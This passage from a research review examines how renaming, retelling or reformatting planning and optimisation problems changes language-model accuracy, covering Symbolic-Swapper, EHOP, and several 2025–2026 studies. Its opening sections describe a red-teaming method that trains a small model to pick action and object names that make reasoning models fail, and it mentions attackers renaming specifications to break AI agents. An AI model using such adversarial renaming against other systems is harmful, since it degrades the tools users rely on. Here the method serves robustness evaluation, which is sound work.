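where P is the target model's probability of success on task t and E averages over the tasks. (Their printed formula puts the minimum over plans, but their text makes clear that they optimise the names.)

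Symbolic-Swapper uses a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to propose a complete set of names for a domain's actions, predicates and objects. A program puts these names into a randomly chosen task, and a larger reasoning model tries to solve it. The small model receives a reward if the plan fails. It proposes four sets at a time, and training makes it more likely to produce names like those that received higher rewards than the others.

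Obadinma and Zhu added three refinements. They first trained the small model on sets of names that had already caused many failures. During the main training, another model read some of the failed reasoning and wrote short notes on what had confused the target. They also rewarded the small model for names whose meanings were far from the originals. On one task, the basic method cut DeepSeek-R1's success rate to 0.27, and the full version cut it to 0.14.

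Several checks keep the renamed tasks fair. Every name must be unique and contain no spaces, and the rest of the task description stays the same. A symbolic solver confirms that each renamed task still has a solution before the target model receives it.

For each condition, Obadinma and Zhu tested 250 instances, five for each set of names, and averaged the results. The scores therefore show the average effect of names chosen to make a model fail, not the worst case. The most damaging set must reduce performance at least as much as the average.

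### Three tasks and four ways of planning

Two of the tasks use a small grid. In Go To Object, an agent must reach a particular object, such as the purple ball, and declare that it has finished. In Unlock, it must fetch a key and open a door. The third task is Blocksworld, with up to five blocks. Obadinma and Zhu chose easy tasks so that failures would come from the names.

They used four planning methods:

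- In direct prompting, the model reads the task and writes a whole plan.
- In backprompting, a verifier checks the plan, and the model gets up to three attempts.
- In step-by-step interaction, using a method called ReACT, the model chooses one action at a time and learns its result before choosing the next.
- In LLMFP, the model turns the task into a formal optimisation problem and writes code to solve it.

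The table gives DeepSeek-R1's success rates. "Prompted names" come from the same small model when asked for deceptive names without being trained to produce them.

| Task | Method | Original | Random words | Prompted names | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | direct | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Unlock | backprompting | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Unlock | step by step | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
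| Unlock | LLMFP | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Go To Object | direct | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Go To Object | backprompting | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Go To Object | step by step | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Go To Object | LLMFP | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Blocksworld | direct | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Blocksworld | backprompting | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Blocksworld | step by step | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
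| Blocksworld | LLMFP | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Unlock with direct prompting is the clearest example of how the average can mislead. Random words lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by only 10 points, but optimised names lowered it by another 59, so a test with random words alone would miss most of the model's dependence on names. On Blocksworld, random words lowered the score by 33 points and optimised names by another 23.

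Some combinations of method and task still scored well. Step-by-step interaction on Go To Object fell only from 1.00 to 0.92, probably because the task is simple and the model gets immediate feedback on each mistake. The same method fell to 0.53 on Unlock, so feedback doesn't solve the problem on every task. Backprompting on Blocksworld still scored 0.76, but it also allows three attempts. A model that solves 33% of tasks per attempt would reach 70% in three attempts if they were independent, so the verifier's comments may have added little.

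LLMFP did surprisingly badly for a method that hands the search to a solver. Solvers ignore odd names, but the language model still has to write the formal problem, and it can get that wrong. On the two grid tasks, Obadinma and Zhu had no suitable solver and gave the model a plan checker instead, so the drop from 0.98 to 0.03 on Unlock is not a failure of solver-based planning.

### Other models and what failure looks like

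DeepSeek-R1 was too expensive to use during training, so a related model, DeepSeek-V3.2, replaced it. Every result above therefore already involves some transfer between models. Obadinma and Zhu also tried the names on three models from other developers. This table gives these three models' success rates under direct prompting with original names, random words, and optimised names, in that order.

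| Task | o4-mini | Qwen3-Next-80B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 0.93 → 0.57 → 0.16 | 0.59 → 0.47 → 0.26 | 0.83 → 0.80 → 0.55 |
| Go To Object | 1.00 → 0.94 → 0.60 | 0.92 → 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.98 → 0.94 → 0.81 |
| Blocksworld | 0.92 → 0.44 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.93 → 0.21 → 0.12 |

The names clearly transfer on Unlock, where they hurt all three models' performance far more than random words did. The evidence for transfer on Blocksworld is weak. Most plans there already failed with random words, and optimising the names lowered scores by only another four to nine points. With 250 instances, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

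The length of the names alone can't explain the failures. The optimised names were longer than random words on Go To Object, at 14.5 characters against 9.5. But among the optimised sets, the most damaging had shorter names than the least damaging, at about 11 characters against 16.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was somewhat shorter with the most damaging optimised names than with the originals, so overlong reasoning doesn't explain its failures on that task either. It contained about 4 self-correcting words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 34 for the least damaging names and 61 for the originals. The count is crude because it includes every "but" and "however", and with five instances per set, chance partly determines which sets look damaging. Still, in one Blocksworld trace that fits the pattern, the model wrote "Perhaps the objects are not what I think", noticed that its first action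 might not be allowed, and submitted the plan anyway.

### Translating the names back

A model could fail under strange names because it can't work out what they stand for. To test this, Obadinma and Zhu told the model that someone had corrupted the names and asked it to replace each one with something sensible. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each replacement matched the function of the original name. Finally, Obadinma and Zhu rewrote the tasks with the model's replacements and had it plan again.

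On Go To Object, o4-mini recovered the function of 82% of the symbols this way, and its success rate rose from 0.60 to 0.98. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, and it recovered the meanings about equally well whether or not the names had made it fail. It could extract the information it needed from the task description when asked, but it hadn't used that information well while planning under the given names.

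The Blocksworld results are much less impressive. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.55 and o4-mini's from 0.40 to 0.64, and the judge marked about half of the symbols correct. Obadinma and Zhu describe this as recovering most of the symbols, which is generous. The judge was told to accept any common object as a translation of a block's letter, and five of the 14 symbols are blocks, so the models may have recovered well under half of the actions and predicates, the names that matter for understanding the rules.

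The test separates working out the rules from planning under the names provided, and on Go To Object it shows that a model can do the first and still fail at the second. It doesn't show that correct meanings produced the recovery, because removing the hostile names may have helped as much as finding the right ones. With random English words, o4-mini scored 0.94 on Go To Object, almost as high as with its own translations. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.55 with its translations and 0.56 with random words.

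The model also got a warning that the names were corrupt, a separate answer to think about them in, and then a clean task description, any of which could have helped. Testing a reasoning model with the warning alone, and then with random words alone, would show which part of the procedure matters.

### Misleading or merely meaningless

A meaningless name removes a true cue, while a misleading name also suggests a particular wrong role. Early planning studies did not clearly separate the two. Valmeekam and colleagues contrasted "deceptive" names with "randomized" ones, but their deceptive names were unrelated words like "feast", which don't suggest any specific mistake about blocks.

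A better comparison is between two of the sets of names given to QwQ-32B. One set calls nearly everything by its opposite: picking up is "release", putting down is "grasp", and a clear block is "occupied". QwQ-32B solved 7% of the puzzles with these names. It solved 29% with the other set, which consists of invented words such as "flixate", and 96% with the original names. Removing the true cues therefore lowered its score by about 67 points, and adding false ones lowered it by another 22. These figures are rough because they come from one model and one set of names of each kind.

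Kharlapenko and colleagues argue that names do most harm when they form a coherent story of their own. The model's scores of 5% with gardening terms and 14% with legal terms support this, but its 27% with cooking terms, slightly above average, does not. The model also scored 5% with a set that calls stacking "connect" and unstacking "disconnect", although those names fit the actions fairly well. It did best with random strings, at 65%, but only because it recognised Blocksworld and translated the puzzle back.

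The optimised names seem to be more confusing than misleading. Symbolic-Swapper's instructions call for deceptive names, but the published examples are mostly random strings or unrelated words run together. The bonus for distant meanings may be partly responsible, because it would tend to steer the system away from opposites like "grasp" and "release", which are closely related in meaning.

Research on computer programs, where variable names raise the same problem, suggests a way to tell the two effects apart. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) points out that a drop in accuracy doesn't show how names affect a model, and tests whether misleading names shift its answers toward what they suggest. A similar test for planning would count how often a model treats an action misleadingly named "grasp" as if it picked things up. Obadinma and Zhu don't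 report such a count, so it's unclear how many of the failures they found come from false cues.

Some evidence from code suggests that misleading names are worse for models than meaningless ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an earlier study of small code models in which misleading names did more harm than random strings. The paper itself found that Claude Opus 4.6 preserved wrong but plausible names when reconstructing disguised programs. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) links misleading names to more high-confidence errors, which are harder for users to catch.

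### When the worst case matters

All the models in Obadinma and Zhu's main comparisons date from 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer, lost only about four points when Corrêa and colleagues gave it random strings, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle names optimised against it. DeepSeek-R1 had also lost little when given random words on Unlock. There seem to be no published results for optimised names on the strongest models of late 2026. Such tests are expensive because they require repeated queries to a reasoning model.

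Even an up-to-date worst-case score wouldn't be a good estimate of everyday performance, because people who write planning files usually choose names to help the reader, and no ordinary process selects names because they make a model fail. Worst-case scores can still be useful in a benchmark if it reports them separately from averages.

The worst case matters most when an attacker can choose the names. Obadinma and Zhu give the example of an attacker who renames the actions in a software specification without changing what they do. The software would still work, and a classical planner would still find its plan, but an AI agent reading the specification might fail to find one. An easy precaution would be to have the agent translate the names before it plans, but the Blocksworld results suggest that this would only partly work.

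## Telling the same problem as a different story

A retold problem has people in it, a reason for every rule and a goal that someone might really have, whereas a renamed Blocksworld task, with its provinces and cravings, makes no sense as a story. Retold problems are also closer to what chatbots receive in practice, because people ask for help with a timetable or a seating plan far more often than they ask to have the nodes of a graph coloured.

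In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) built a dataset, Everyday Hard Optimization Problems (EHOP), to measure how much the story matters. They call a retelling of the same mathematical problem a "costume".

EHOP's problems occur in everyday planning, but they are optimisation problems, not classical planning tasks. They have no states and no actions with preconditions and effects. The answer is a grouping, a selection or an ordering, and it is correct only if no better one exists, whereas a plan validator accepts any plan that works.

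### Three problems and nine costumes

| Problem | Textbook form | Costumes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | colour the nodes of a network with as few colours as possible, so that connected nodes differ | student groups without friends; birthday parties without exes; taekwondo warm-up rooms without opponents |
| Knapsack | choose the most valuable items that stay within a weight limit | orders at a lemonade stand; sights in Paris; party decorations |
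| Travelling salesman | find the shortest round trip through all the cities | daily tasks; exercise activities; seats at a round UN table |

All three problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly, but small instances are still manageable. The random half of EHOP has 150 instances of each problem, each with four to nine nodes or cities, or four to 24 items.

In the student costume, nodes become students, connections become friendships and colours become groups. Some costumes also rescale the numbers, which leaves the best selection the same. For example, an item of 1 kg becomes a sight that takes 10 minutes, and a limit of 1 kg becomes a limit of 10 minutes. Others add details that are implicit in the textbook version, such as the statement in the daily-tasks costume that switching between two tasks takes equally long in either direction.

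Duchnowski and colleagues also made a harder set of 400 instances, all of which a greedy method fails to solve. This method takes whatever looks best at each step, and it solves 98% of the random colouring instances, 75% of the knapsack ones and 31% of the travelling salesman ones. Every instance in both sets appears in eight versions, because the textbook form and the three costumes each have an inverted counterpart, making 6,800 problem descriptions in total.

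### Inverting a problem

An inversion reverses a rule or an objective and adjusts the data so that the original solution can still be recovered. The knapsack problem can be inverted in this way.

Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 weigh 3, 4 and 5 kg and are worth 4, 5 and 6 euros, and the bag holds 7 kg. The goal in the inverted problem is to find the *least* valuable selection that weighs *at least* 5 kg, which is the total weight minus the old limit (12 − 7). The table lists every way of dividing the items.

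| Packed | Weight | Value | Left out | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2, 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1, 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 1, 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 1, 2 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1, 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 15 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

The packed items weigh at most 7 kg in the top five rows, and the items left out weigh at least 5 kg in exactly the same rows. Among these, the row with the highest packed value (9) also has the lowest left-out value (6). The original solution is therefore items 1 and 2, and the inverted solution is item 3, which the original left out.

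Choosing which items to pack can always be restated as choosing which to leave behind. Let W and V be the total weight and value of all the items, and let C be the weight limit. If the packed items weigh w and are worth v, the items left behind weigh W − w and are worth V − v. So w ≤ C exactly when W − w ≥ C′, where C′ = W − C, and maximizing v minimizes V − v.

The example is a flawed test, though, because a model that overlooked the inversion and looked for the *most* valuable selection of at most 5 kg would also answer "item 3". The two answers coincide because item 3 weighs exactly 5 kg. Such a coincidence is less likely with more items and larger numbers.

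In the inverted travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the longest round trip. Each distance d becomes m − d + s, where m is the largest distance and s is a small constant chosen at random for each instance. A round trip through n cities has n legs, so its new length is n(m + s) minus its old length, and the shortest trip becomes the longest.

Inverted graph colouring forbids two *unconnected* nodes from sharing a colour. The new network is the complement of the original, connecting exactly the pairs of nodes that the original did not, so the same colouring solves both problems.

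### Standard models

Duchnowski and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off. The table gives the percentage of random instances each model solved optimally after seeing one example with written-out reasoning. The three numbers are for the textbook form, the three costumes averaged together, and the inverted textbook form.

| Problem | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B |
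|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 60.0 → 55.3 → 0.7 | 52.0 → 32.4 → 0.0 | 54.7 → 53.3 → 10.7 |
| Knapsack | 50.0 → 47.8 → 45.3 | 37.3 → 32.9 → 11.3 | 36.7 → 34.7 → 13.3 |
| Travelling salesman | 37.3 → 28.2 → 28.0 | 25.3 → 17.3 → 10.0 | 27.3 → 21.8 → 5.3 |

The study also tried three other ways of prompting, which makes 36 combinations of model, problem and prompt. Changing the story lowered accuracy in 32 of them, so the effect is real, but the loss exceeded 20 points in only two. Inversions lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in 14. The paper's summary combines the two kinds of change and reports that accuracy often fell by more than 20 points, but most of those drops came from inversions.

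Both large losses from costumes occurred when GPT-4o used a solver. The model writes a Python program that describes the problem to Gurobi, an optimisation package, which then finds the best answer. GPT-4o solved 56% of textbook colouring instances this way but only 12% of costumed ones. In the taekwondo costume, 99% of its programs failed to run. A programming mistake that recurs in one costume can therefore look like a failure to understand the story.

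### Reasoning models

The study included two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. Both date from 2025 and are well behind current models. The numbers follow the same order as before.

| Problem | Method | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | alone | 100.0 → 97.1 → 38.0 | 77.3 → 77.6 → 34.7 |
| Knapsack | alone | 62.7 → 62.4 → 67.3 | 28.7 → 27.3 → 28.0 |
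| Travelling salesman | alone | 34.7 → 22.7 → 28.0 | 14.7 → 13.8 → 16.7 |
| Graph colouring | with solver | 91.3 → 97.1 → 51.3 | 76.0 → 78.9 → 75.3 |
| Knapsack | with solver | 98.0 → 99.3 → 98.7 | 86.7 → 78.7 → 81.3 |
| Travelling salesman | with solver | 82.0 → 76.4 → 71.3 | 56.0 → 43.8 → 56.0 |

On its own, DeepSeek-R1 solved every random colouring instance in textbook form. Its score fell by only 2.9 points with costumes, but by 62 with inversion. On the travelling salesman problem, costumes lowered its score by 12 points. Inverting the knapsack problem raised the model's score by 4.6 points, but that is only seven more instances out of 150 and could easily be luck.

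Scores also varied from story to story. DeepSeek-R1's average knapsack score hardly changed when the problem was retold, but the model scored 52% on lemonade orders, 55% on sights in Paris and 81% on party decorations. It's unclear why the decorations version was so much easier than the textbook version about a bag of valuables.

Duchnowski and colleagues take this volatility as evidence against a robust reasoning mechanism, but their detailed results suggest that token limits explain part of it. They read 100 of DeepSeek-R1's failures without the solver and found that in 93 of them the model had reached its token limit before settling on an answer. It tended to try as many candidate solutions as it could and to check each intermediate result repeatedly. The limit was about 10,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and about 4,000 for Qwen, compared with 65,536 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the planning tests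 by Corrêa and colleagues.

On the travelling salesman problem, DeepSeek-R1 gave usable answers to 35% of the textbook instances and 23% of the costumed ones, and all of those answers were optimal. The whole 12-point gap therefore comes from how often the model finished, and a higher limit might have shrunk or removed it.

Telling the problem as a different story could easily make a model take longer. With nine cities, the textbook prompt has about 390 words and the daily-tasks version about 600, so a model that keeps going back over the data has more to reread. The researchers rule out prompt length as an explanation because the versions are of similar length, but that is a generous description of this difference.

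The solver removes most of this burden, since the model only has to describe the problem correctly. With the solver, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on colouring and knapsack problems told as stories than on the textbook versions. It did worse only on the travelling salesman, and only because of the UN table story, where it solved 50%, against 82% for the textbook form. It scored above 86% on the other two stories.

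The researchers reviewed 100 failures with the solver, and most were clerical. In 41, DeepSeek-R1 kept writing after its answer, often breaking the required format. Another 32 came from Python errors such as unclosed parentheses, and 20 came from miscopying the problem, such as leaving out a connection between two nodes.

### Recognising the textbook problem

Someone who realises that the birthday parties are a colouring problem can use what they know about colouring. DeepSeek-R1 often recognised the underlying problem. Duchnowski and colleagues searched its reasoning for the problem's name or a closely related term. When the model worked without the solver, they found such a term in 97% of the costumed colouring instances, 79% of the knapsack ones and 46% of the travelling salesman ones. Costumes also reduced the model's performance most on the travelling salesman problem, which fits the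 idea that recognition helps. But three problems are too few to establish a pattern, and the search also counts remarks like "this almost looks like Knapsack, but".

A more direct test is to tell the model what the problem resembles. The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's prompts that named the textbook problem, and the results were mixed:

- With the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy on student groups rose from 26% to 63%, so the hint helped it a great deal in writing the program.
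- Without the solver, the costumed knapsack came out 18 points ahead of the textbook form. The hint had lowered the textbook score from 50% to 34%, while the score for lemonade orders stayed at about 52%.
- On inverted colouring with the solver, the score fell from 15% to 3%. The hint named a problem whose usual rule was the opposite of the one in the prompt.

Naming the underlying problem can give a model the clues that a new story hides, but it can also push the model towards the wrong rule. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) studies retellings in constraint programming, where a model writes a formal description of a problem for a solver. It retells a car production problem as one about fitting knapsacks with accessories. According to the paper, a model's familiarity with the car version may have influenced how it formulated the problem.

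### Is an inverted problem a fair comparison?

Duchnowski and colleagues say that the original and inverted colouring problems are equally difficult because the same colouring solves both. This is true of the underlying search but not of everything a reader has to do. The complement of a network lists different connections, sometimes many more. Nine nodes form 36 pairs, so a network with 10 connections has a complement with 26. The inverted task is also a known problem called clique cover, in which the nodes must be divided into as few groups as possible so that every node in a group is connected to every other. Calling these groups "colours" invites the reader to apply the standard rule of graph colouring, which the inversion contradicts.

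DeepSeek-R1's results let us separate the effect of the unfamiliar rule from that of the misleading wording, because EHOP also inverts the costumes. In the inverted student costume, for example, only friends may share a group. The table shows percentages of the random colouring instances.

| Version | Optimal | Broke the rule | No usable answer | Optimal with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.3 |
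| Costumes | 97.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 97.1 |
| Inverted textbook | 38.0 | 49.3 | 12.7 | 51.3 |
| Inverted costumes | 81.1 | 0.2 | 18.5 | 97.6 |

Inversion lowered scores by 62 points in textbook language but only 16 in costume, and nearly all of the loss in costume came from missing answers. With the solver, inverting the costumes made no difference. The inverted costumes contain the same mathematical problem, so the large gap in the textbook version must come mainly from how the rule is stated. The comparison is imperfect because the inverted costumes also state the rule more clearly. The textbook prompt marks the reversal with a single word, "unconnected", while the student prompt gives the rule twice.

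Qwen lost 43 points on inverted textbook colouring for a different reason. It never broke the rule, but it gave no usable answer for 65% of the instances, up from 21% on the original. Two models can therefore show gaps of the same size when one misapplies the rule and the other runs out of tokens.

To test whether the models simply overlooked the reversal, Duchnowski and colleagues counted how many of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the ordinary rule. The average over the three problems was 10% with a worked example and 16% with the solver, so they conclude that the errors have a deeper cause than misreading a word. But the figures for colouring alone were 29% and 47%, while those for the other two problems were close to zero. The count also excludes every case where GPT-4o attempted the ordinary problem and got that wrong too. Misreading may well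 explain a good part of the colouring gap.

*OPT-Engine* (2026) found that accuracy stayed largely stable when a problem's wording or objective changed, but dropped substantially when even simple constraints were added. EHOP's results partly agree. Reversing the objective in the travelling salesman problem lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by seven points, while reversing the constraint in colouring lowered it by 62. But the model's score rose on the inverted knapsack problem, which reverses both the objective and the constraint.

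Inversion is a fair test of whether a model follows the stated rule, which matters to anyone whose problem differs slightly from a famous one. Its results shouldn't be averaged with those for costumes, because it is a poor way to find out whether a model can recognise a problem when only the presentation changes. We also don't know how people would do on inverted problems. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) treats EHOP as a test on material unlike the training data, and points out that EHOP had no human participants. Someone who had just taken a course on graph colouring might well get the reversed rule wrong too.

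### Costumes for planning domains

*Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025) brings the idea to classical planning. In generalised planning, the goal is a single program that can solve every task in a planning domain. In the paper's system, a language model writes a strategy in pseudocode and tries it on six small tasks. The plan validator VAL checks the resulting plans, and the model revises the strategy. The model then turns the strategy into a Python program and debugs it in a similar way.

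They gave every action, predicate and object in seven planning domains a new name that fits a different story. In Ferry, a boat carries cars between locations. In the new story, a squirrel jumps between trees and moves nuts. They also made anonymised versions with names like "action_1". Both kinds of version are formally renamings, because the PDDL structure stays the same, but a reader can tell what each action does only from the story names.

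The table gives the percentage of test tasks that GPT-4o's programs solved, averaged over three runs.

| Planning domain | Original | Costumed | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Gripper | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| Heavy | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hiking | 33 | 100 | 67 |
| Miconic | 68 | 67 | 33 |
| Spanner | 33 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 76 | 76 | 35 |

Telling the problem as a different story made no difference on average, but using anonymous names more than halved the score. Stein and colleagues conclude that models don't only replicate solutions from their training data but can also reason about strategies, as long as the names connect to the real world.

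The identical averages are partly a coincidence, since a large gain in Hiking offset losses in Gripper and Spanner. With three runs, one program's success or failure can move a domain's score by 33 points. The averages for the best run in each domain were 100% for the originals, 86% for the retold versions and 62% for the anonymised versions. The entire loss in the retold versions came from Spanner, which fell from 100% to zero. The overall ranking still seems reliable, because the gap for the anonymised versions is so large in Ferry and Heavy.

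These results seem to conflict with those of Kharlapenko and colleagues, whose reasoning model solved only 5% of Blocksworld puzzles when the names came from gardening. A likely reason is that some stories fit the rules of the original problem better than others. Much the same common sense applies to a squirrel moving nuts between trees as to a ferry moving cars, so the new story leads to the right expectations, while a story whose ordinary logic conflicts with the rules is misleading. The tasks also differed, since GPT-4o received repeated feedback and had to write a program, whereas the Blocksworld model had to find each plan itself.

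The squirrel domain probably never appeared in GPT-4o's training data, but transport problems certainly did. A model that recognises the squirrel as a vehicle can reuse a familiar strategy. This ability is useful but narrower than working out a strategy from scratch.

### Results for newer models

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses larger samples and more recent models. Its benchmark has 474 games, each at five levels of difficulty. A program hides something, such as a number or the structure of a network, and the model asks questions until it is ready to answer. In a very simple game of this kind, the hidden number is between 1 and 4, and the model may ask whether it is odd. These aren't classical planning tasks, because the model must discover facts that a planning task would state at the start.

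Language models retold the games in five settings: education, healthcare, transport, manufacturing and law. For example, the nodes of a network might become patients who have been in contact with each other. The table shows success rates averaged over the five levels.

| Model | Abstract game | Retold game | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 69.1 | 5.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6 | 71.3 | 2.4 |
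| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 43.3 | 0.4 |

The gaps are small, and a few models did slightly better on the retold games at individual levels. Both Gemini models lost accuracy at every level, so chance probably doesn't explain their losses. Fan and colleagues call Claude 4.5 the most stable model, although three others have smaller average gaps. Those three also solve far fewer games, so their accuracy has less room to fall.

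EHOP retells familiar textbook problems as new stories, so models may do worse on the stories because they no longer recognise the problem. Fan and colleagues generated their own abstract games, so there was no famous original to recognise, yet models still did somewhat worse on the story versions. The extra text may be one cause, since inserting irrelevant text into the games lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about four points and GPT-5.4's by about six. The automatic rewriting may also have made some rules less clear.

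*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of this kind, reports much larger losses. Models had to write programs to solve pairs of related problems, one hard and one easy, such as colouring a network with three colours and with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly rewrote each problem to try to make four coding models fail, while automatic checks made sure the answers stayed the same. The rewriting lowered average accuracy from 61.4% to 41.9% on the hard problems and from 86.0% to 56.4% on the easy ones.

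The rewriting process favoured versions that caused failures, as the previous experiments did with optimised names, so these figures don't show what an ordinary change of story does. A new setting was also only one of eleven rewriting strategies. Others stated limits indirectly or made an easy problem look as though it needed advanced methods. Performance fell more on the easy problems than on the hard ones, which suggests that models do well on easy problems partly because they notice that the problems are easy. The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, still solved 94% of the easy problems and 68% of the hard ones in the finished benchmark.

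### Different stories, different behaviour

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) shows that a story can change what a model does, though it doesn't compare the model's scores. It uses three investigation games built with the same framework. In one, a student traces a disease on a tropical island; in another, a support engineer looks for an IT fault; and in the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages, six locations and four types of action: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around.

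Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b played 1,890 sessions in all. They also received one of ten personas, such as "methodical and thorough" or "hands-on". The table shows the share of their actions they used for each way of gathering information. Each range covers the three models' averages.

| Action | Disease | IT fault | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| talk | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
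| test | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

All three models talked most on the island, read most in the IT office and tested most in the mansion. For these actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. The IT game has five characters and the others have seven, but that difference is far too small to explain why the models talked roughly five times as much on the island.

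Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to associations in the training data, where medicine goes with consultation and IT with documentation. To test this, they predicted that a fourth game, set in a kitchen, would produce more talking than the average of the first three, and it did (21% against 18%). They also replaced the action names with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA" in 21 sessions with GPT-4o. Talking on the island rose from 31% to 52%, so the tendency to talk didn't depend on the word "talk".

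Taking a different approach in each story can be reasonable. If the IT documents hold the best clues, reading them is sensible, and sessions with more reading did succeed more often in that game. The evidence is mixed for Wang and colleagues' claim that the habits in the other two games mostly hurt performance. More talking on the island went with less success for GPT-4o but slightly more for Llama. More testing in the mansion went with less success for Llama and gpt-oss-120b but had no clear link to success for GPT-4o. These are correlations, and a model may talk or test more because it is already stuck.

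Researchers have also used new stories to test whether models reason about a puzzle or remember it. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) keeps the logic of classic puzzles about who knows what, such as Muddy Children, but replaces the familiar story.

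## Changing the notation, the prompt or the form of the answer

A researcher can change the form of a problem without changing its names or story, by writing it in another notation, organising the prompt differently or asking for another kind of answer.

| Change | Example | What stays the same | What changes for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| notation | PDDL instead of English | the task and its plans, if the translation is exact | what it has to read |
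| prompt | rules sorted by purpose in a fixed layout | the task, but not always the information | how much of the work the prompt has already done |
| answer | a program instead of a list of moves | the task and its plans | what it has to produce |

### The same task in another notation

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the starting state can be written compactly as [[3, 2, 1], [], []]. In PDDL the same state takes six facts, three for what each disk rests on and three for the disk and pegs that are clear, plus a list of which disks are smaller than which. The compact version is quicker to read, but the reader has to know that the last number in a list is the top disk.

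Maps have a similar drawback. A person looking at a drawing of a Sokoban level can see at once which squares touch, but a language model reads the drawing as one long line of text, in which a square and the one below it are separated by a row's worth of characters.

A controlled comparison of two notations would keep the facts, names, examples and answer format the same. The closest is early work by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which GPT-4 solved two to three times as many Blocksworld tasks in English as in PDDL. When the names were replaced with irrelevant words, it solved fewer than 5% in either notation. English therefore helped much less with these names, perhaps because ordinary sentences had mainly helped GPT-4 use what it knew about blocks. But scores this low leave little room for a difference between notations, and the two kinds of prompt also differed in how much they stated explicitly.

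There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for reasoning models, and comparing results from separate studies can't replace one. GPT-5 solved 92.5% of PlanBench's random-string tasks in English and 42% of the renamed competition tasks in PDDL, but the competition tasks are far larger, so we can't infer the effect of notation from these scores.

Other studies measure only how well models translate plain language into PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. A year and a half earlier, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) had found that most models struggled to turn plain-language instructions into fully correct PDDL problems.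 Newer models explain some of the improvement, but they also had less to translate, since a goal is only one part of a problem file.

Reading PDDL is probably not a major obstacle in itself. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) notes that the training data of all modern models should include PDDL.

### A structured description of the rules

Goh, Kos and Goel (2026) changed the notation and the organisation of the prompt at the same time in *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks*. They replaced PlanBench's plain-text rules with a description in JSON, a format that stores data as labelled, nested entries. The description follows the Task-Method-Knowledge framework, which educators have used to explain procedures to students. For example, picking up a block is a task with conditions that hold before and after it. The task is linked to a method for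 carrying it out, and a third part defines the objects and relations that the task and method refer to.

The table shows the percentage of Blocksworld tasks solved with plain text and then with the structured description.

| Model | Original names | Irrelevant words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6 → 39.7 | 0 → 3.8 | 0 → 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 → 45.3 | 0 → 5.5 | 0.8 → 4.8 |
| o1-mini | 56.7 → 57.0 | 19.1 → 16.8 | 9.3 → 27.0 |
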